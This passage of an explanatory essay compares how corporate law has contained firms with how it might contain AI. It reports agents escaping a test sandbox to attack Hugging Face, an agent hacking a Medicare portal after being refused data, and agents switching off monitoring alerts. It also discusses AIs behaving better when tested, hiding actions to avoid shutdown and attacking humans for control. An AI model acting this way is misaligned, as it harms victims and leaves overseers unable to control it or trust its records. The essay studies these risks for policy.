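The aviation system also gives people a reason to report mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting programme for pilots and others, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The authorities give up some punishment to get much more information. Under the 1976 chemical law, by contrast, reporting a danger mostly created trouble for the company that did it.

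Regulation wasn't the only reason flying became safer. Engines and navigation became much more reliable, and pilots risk their own lives along with their passengers'. Airlines and manufacturers also lose business when people are afraid to fly. But safety improved across the whole industry, over decades in which airlines competed fiercely on price.

The approval stage failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing pilots misled the agency about how the software worked. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but kept the aircraft flying, even after estimating that December that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime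 without a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing another 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX four and a half months after its first crash, too late to prevent a second but much faster than the response to tobacco or PFOA. US airlines could not fly the aircraft again for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The criminal fine, part of a settlement that spared the company a trial, was $243.6 million. The grounding was therefore a much greater threat to Boeing than the fine. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

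### When law works

These cases suggest that law contains firms best when the harm is visible, traceable to its source, reversible and slower to develop than the legal response. A plane crash is on the news within hours, whereas people near Parkersburg drank PFOA for decades without having heard of it. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a part or a decision, but no doctor can tell from a tumour which company's cigarettes caused it, or whether cigarettes did.

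"Reversible" must mean that the harm stops when the activity does, since nothing reverses a death in a plane crash. Grounding the 737 MAX immediately ended the danger from its software. DuPont stopped using PFOA by 2013, but the chemical remains in the environment and leaves the human body only slowly. The speed of a harm must also be judged relative to the speed of the law. Tobacco harmed people slowly, but the law responded even more slowly, and millions of people had died by 1998.

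Licensing can make up for the lack of some of these conditions because it applies before any harm occurs. Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first held up its approval. She thought the company's evidence was poor, and by insisting on more she protected people from a harm nobody had predicted. Licensing works this way only if the regulator can refuse approval and someone other than the applicant checks the evidence.

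DuPont's handling of CFCs is a useful test of the conditions. The company was the largest maker of these gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and damage the ozone layer. The harm was invisible, global and slow to reverse, which should have made it as hard to control as PFOA. But governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, 13 years after two chemists had identified the danger, and DuPont announced the following year that it would phase them out. Scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer, only a few companies made the gases, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. During the same years, DuPont was releasing PFOA into the Ohio River. Shapira and Zingales note that an obituary of Richard Heckert, its chief executive at the time, praised him for ending CFC production.

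## What corporate law predicts for containing AI

Courts and regulators control a company by acting on something it has, such as money, managers, files or permission to operate. An AI system has hardly any of these, but the company that built or runs it usually has them all. Lawmakers can therefore hold the company responsible for what its AI does, much as they hold it responsible for a faulty product or a careless employee. Nearly all existing law does this, while several of the more inventive proposals try to address the law to the AI itself.

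### What each lever would act on

| Lever | Applied to the firm | Applied to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Damages and fines | Take the shareholders' money | Nothing to take, unless an AI can own property |
| Punishing officers | Threatens the managers who approved a project | No officers, and nobody to imprison |
| Reputation | Customers and investors can leave | The developer can release a successor under a new name |
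| Records | Courts can demand emails and reports | Detailed logs of its actions, which the firm holds |
| Shutdown | An order can halt the business | Stops the harm if no copy is running elsewhere |

A fine might deter an AI in principle. Money helps with almost any goal, so an AI that had some would have a reason to keep it. But no AI legally owns anything today, so a fine would fall on someone else. Switching an AI off is a good way to stop it doing harm, but the threat of being switched off may not deter it. An AI that, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, can't achieve its goal once it is off might respond to the threat by hiding what it does.

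The law already makes employers generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, unless the employee was on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". An AI company might similarly argue that its software acted on its own, but California ruled out that defence from January 2026. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

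### Two break-ins in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 tested how well the law can constrain an AI through its developer. Both involved agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running the agents itself.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000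 messages on an unauthorized message board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, while Hugging Face thought they were after the test's answers.

The other incident took place in June but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

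| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI links it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face, a technology company under a noisy attack, noticed within days, but the Australian government never noticed the Medicare breach. The public heard about it after 97 days. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the prime minister announced it 14 days later.

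The last delay was partly the government's fault. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't read it for nearly 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on the 15th, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and ordered investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. A legal reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54.

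OpenAI found the breach by reviewing the logs of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Such logs make AI agents easier to investigate than companies made of people. DuPont could not have replayed every conversation its managers had about PFOA, and the public saw its memos only because a court forced the company to hand them over.

But OpenAI also controls its own logs. California alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 incidents to the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. But the state also cites OpenAI's own report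 in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and logs are useful evidence only while the AI can't tamper with them.

### Who has faced consequences

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff against OpenAI, but it indicated that it wouldn't sue, and in September Nvidia announced a deal to buy it. The founder of a small legal nonprofit decided that "somebody" had to sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). His group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued on 29 September and asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's systems out of other people's computers.

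The group's suit has two problems. First, since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, and no agent is known to have hacked the group. Second, the state's computer crime law covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission, and barring the defense that the AI acted alone doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what it was doing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

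California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having suffered a loss. On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that the state had singled it out (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That may be true, but a problem known to every major lab would make the next incident easier to foresee.

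The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Only about a third of the incidents had become public, and if that were the chance of having to pay, the penalty would deter OpenAI only from risks that saved it less than about $133,000. But courts can count many more violations than that. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by treating pieces of marketing for its pelvic mesh implants as separate violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change its practices, and an order to stop testing in a particular way could cost the company far more than a fine.

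Neither suit over Hugging Face names an executive. Florida did name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when it sued the company in June over harm from ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The civil case won't send him to prison, but it might affect him personally, unlike a fine borne by shareholders.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported in early November that the agency had taken no action against either company and given no date for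 the testimony.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI says its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both could be right if people set the goal and the agents chose how to reach it. Ferguson's account makes it easier to blame the company, but California's new rule is meant to make it matter less which account is right.

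The investigation also covers METR, though that doesn't mean anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. In aviation, by contrast, the law protects crash investigators' reports. If helping to investigate an AI incident exposes an organization to a subpoena, fewer may volunteer.

In Australia nobody seems likely to pay anything. An inquiry was supposed to consider criminal charges, but by November the government had concluded that the agent broke no current law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is a different explanation, and it leaves open what the police would have found.

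Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He plans a new regulator, deadlines for reporting incidents, and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, similar to what aviation offers pilots. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that developers would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models. Officials are considering a crime of failing to prevent an AI from causing harm. British law has treated bribery in a similar way since 2011. A company is guilty of an offence if its agent pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any director knew about the bribe, and knowledge is also the hardest thing to prove about an AI.

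### What the law requires now

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. But these duties apply to models placed on the European market, so a company in San Francisco could argue that they don't cover an experimental agent it uses internally.

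American rules are patchier. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but it counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack would probably have to qualify on other grounds, if at all. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits from 2028. Arthur Andersen's failure as an auditor suggests that how well these audits work may depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

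On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Asked if it was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). No court can enforce a moral duty, but the FTC or a state can sue a company for deception if it tells customers it has safeguards that it doesn't have. Bonta's case rests partly on such promises, though a company can avoid this kind of liability by promising less.

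### When competitors won't stop

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The reported reason was competition, not lawsuits. Anthropic may simply be more honest now about what it would have done anyway. Still, the change shows how much a firm's restraint depends on its rivals, since restraint doesn't reduce harm if customers move to a less careful competitor.

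Companies sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, after its agents' visits to American government websites became public. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to recent voluntary pauses while calling for stricter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). A firm that has already paused has an interest in making its rivals pause too.

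The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models become until people can understand and monitor them better. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a private agreement could conflict with competition law, which treats rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel. A government limit would avoid this problem and also bind companies that didn't want to agree.

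The incidents did little to damage Anthropic's reputation with investors. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company warned that the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. Its shares then rose 17 per cent in one day. Buyers may have judged that the company would handle its problems well, or that any penalty would be small compared with its growth.

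Legal control through a firm also assumes that somebody can control the firm. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, a forum post, describes how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and how pressure from employees and investors then brought him back and changed the board. The post compares this to an AI resisting its off switch. A reader who worked at Google DeepMind objected that many of the post's complaints would apply equally to individual safety researchers. The reply was that researchers have far less power, so their bad incentives do less damage. That seems right, but employees and investors also exercised a kind of control over the company when they overruled its board.

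### Instructions with gaps

OpenAI asked its agent to research medical spending and presumably didn't think to tell it not to hack the Australian government. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this kind of omission to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write a contract that states what each side must do in every possible situation. The reward that engineers give an AI in training is incomplete for the same reason.

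Employment contracts are full of gaps too, but people fill most of them without being told. Suppose you pay someone to carry boxes across a room and somebody puts a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it. He knows that people don't want their things broken, that he might lose his job, and that a court would probably read a duty of care into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI researchers should try to build systems that can draw on these outside norms as people do. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) makes the same comparison and treats the complete contract as an ideal that designers can't reach.

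This explains the Medicare case well. A human researcher who was refused the data would normally have asked for permission or given up. But the proposal needs an AI that acts on norms, and an AI can know them without acting on them. Facebook's staff knew that people valued friendships offline, and Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software was illegal. The agent may also have known that hacking was wrong. Courts fill gaps in a contract by making a party pay for a bad reading of it, which puts no pressure on an AI with nothing to lose.

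### An AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. The law would give these agents duties without the rights of a person. Companies are an unusual precedent for this, since their duties came with the rights to own property and sue.

Framing the duty around what a human may legally do would help with the Medicare agent. Computer offences usually depend on a person's intentions, so a person who hacked the portal could well have committed a crime even if the agent broke no Australian law. An agent that only avoided breaking the law as written might therefore still have hacked the portal. Designers would need to tell the agent to behave as though the law applied to it.

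*Law-Following AI 1*, a forum post with an early version of the idea, drew the objection that law is a crude substitute for what people want, and that designers should aim directly for what people want. Its author replied that an AI need follow only a chosen set of laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that obeyed the law than ones that ignored it. The reply is persuasive as an argument for law as a second-best target, because people disagree about what they want but have already debated and written down many laws.

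The technical objection is more worrying. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the legal side is workable but doubts that developers can keep an agent obedient. An agent might comply during tests and stop when nobody is watching. OpenAI's rules didn't stop the agents that broke out in July. A law-following design would need a better way to make an AI follow any rule, and finding one is most of the alignment problem.

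### Giving AI something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes copying the part of corporate law that O'Keefe and colleagues leave out. Under the proposal, AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The paper focuses on AIs that have their own goals and could one day fight humans for control.

They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace to fighting each other. Suppose peace is worth 5 to each side. If only one attacks, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 2. An AI that expects peace should attack, because 8 is more than 5. If it expects an attack, it should still attack, because 2 is more than nothing. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets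 2 instead of 5.

A right not to be harmed wouldn't change this much, according to Salib and Goldstein, because it gives neither side more to gain from peace. Trade would. Many small deals also let each side see whether the other keeps its word without risking much. Suppose trade is worth c a year to the AI, a successful attack is worth T once and ends all trade, and the AI values each year's income at a fraction δ of the previous year's. It does better to keep trading if

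c / (1 − δ) > T.

If c is 10 and δ is 0.9, trade is worth 100 in total, so the AI gains more from trading than from an attack worth 60. But if human work becomes less useful and c falls to 5, trade is worth only 50 and the AI gains more from attacking. As with Matuschak's loggers and monkeys, the arrangement lasts only while humans have something the AI wants and can't easily take.

Rights would also let courts fine an AI or make it buy insurance. But an AI that can own property can accumulate it, and one that works nonstop and never dies might eventually own a great deal. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people could lose influence in roughly this way without any AI breaking a rule. The proposal makes more sense as a way to avoid war with AIs that are already about as strong as we are than as a way to control weaker ones.

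### Companies with nobody in charge

An AI may not need new rights to act like a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern showed in 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement requiring it to do whatever a program decides, and then leave it with no human members. The program would then control a legal person without being one. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that this is possible because an agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output. It is uncertain whether courts would accept the last human member's departure.

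LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, thinks the result would be dangerous. He expects such companies to do best at crime and terrorism, where having no humans helps most because there is nobody to arrest or call as a witness. The program could also trade under the company's name without revealing that it is a program. Most countries let algorithms control most kinds of company, and a company can easily move to another jurisdiction. Governments also compete for registrations, so a country that banned the arrangement would lose them to another. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. In 2021 the US Congress required most small companies to name their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

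LoPucki assumed that AI would be capable enough by the 2070s. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objected that companies run by humans already behave as he fears and that governments rarely punish the humans. The record partly supports this, but Stewart Parnell went to prison, and employees expose some frauds. A company with no humans would lack even these restraints. Requiring every company to name a person who answers for it would be an easy precaution, although criminals could pay someone to lend a name.

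### Where the experience should carry over

Corporate law should work fairly well on AI if the harm is visible, investigators can trace it to a system, the system is too weak to evade its owner, and the owner can pay. Most ordinary failures of commercial AI will probably meet these conditions. If a company's agent deletes a customer's accounts or breaks into a rival's server, the company will have lawyers, assets and logs, and the victim will have a claim. Orders that delay a product or change how the company tests should influence the company more than fines at current rates, as grounding the 737 MAX hurt Boeing more than its criminal fine did.

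Deadlines should help if they come with some leniency. If Australia adopts both, companies will probably report incidents within days of finding them, not after a month. But they won't find incidents any sooner unless the law also requires them to look. Without that requirement, a company that faces a lawsuit for every incident in its logs has a reason to search them less carefully, much as DuPont put off studying PFOA until somebody sued. A fall in reported incidents would then be a bad sign if agents were becoming more capable and more common.

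Liability will probably fail when nobody responsible for the system can pay for the damage. A small company that causes a billion dollars of damage with a model it downloaded will go bankrupt, and the victims will collect very little. Compulsory insurance would help with damage of that size, but not with a catastrophe larger than any insurer could cover. In that case, the threat of damages would put no more than the company's assets at risk.

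Law that acts after the event is also likely to fail if the harm is quick and permanent. The attack on Hugging Face was over in two and a half days, and OpenAI took another week to learn that its agents were responsible. Australia's home affairs minister claimed that the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to ten hours. If agents with those abilities could do irreversible damage, a regulator would have to act before anyone ran them, even in internal tests.

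That makes licensing the best hope for the most dangerous systems, as it was for thalidomide. But Frances Kelsey could rely on a drug having the same effects whether or not a regulator was watching. If an AI can recognize a test and behave better during it, the results will be much weaker evidence for granting a licence. Volkswagen's cars lowered their emissions during tests for years, until researchers caught them by measuring emissions on the road. Regulators could also monitor an AI in ordinary use, but this would work only if any harm it did was mild enough to correct afterwards.
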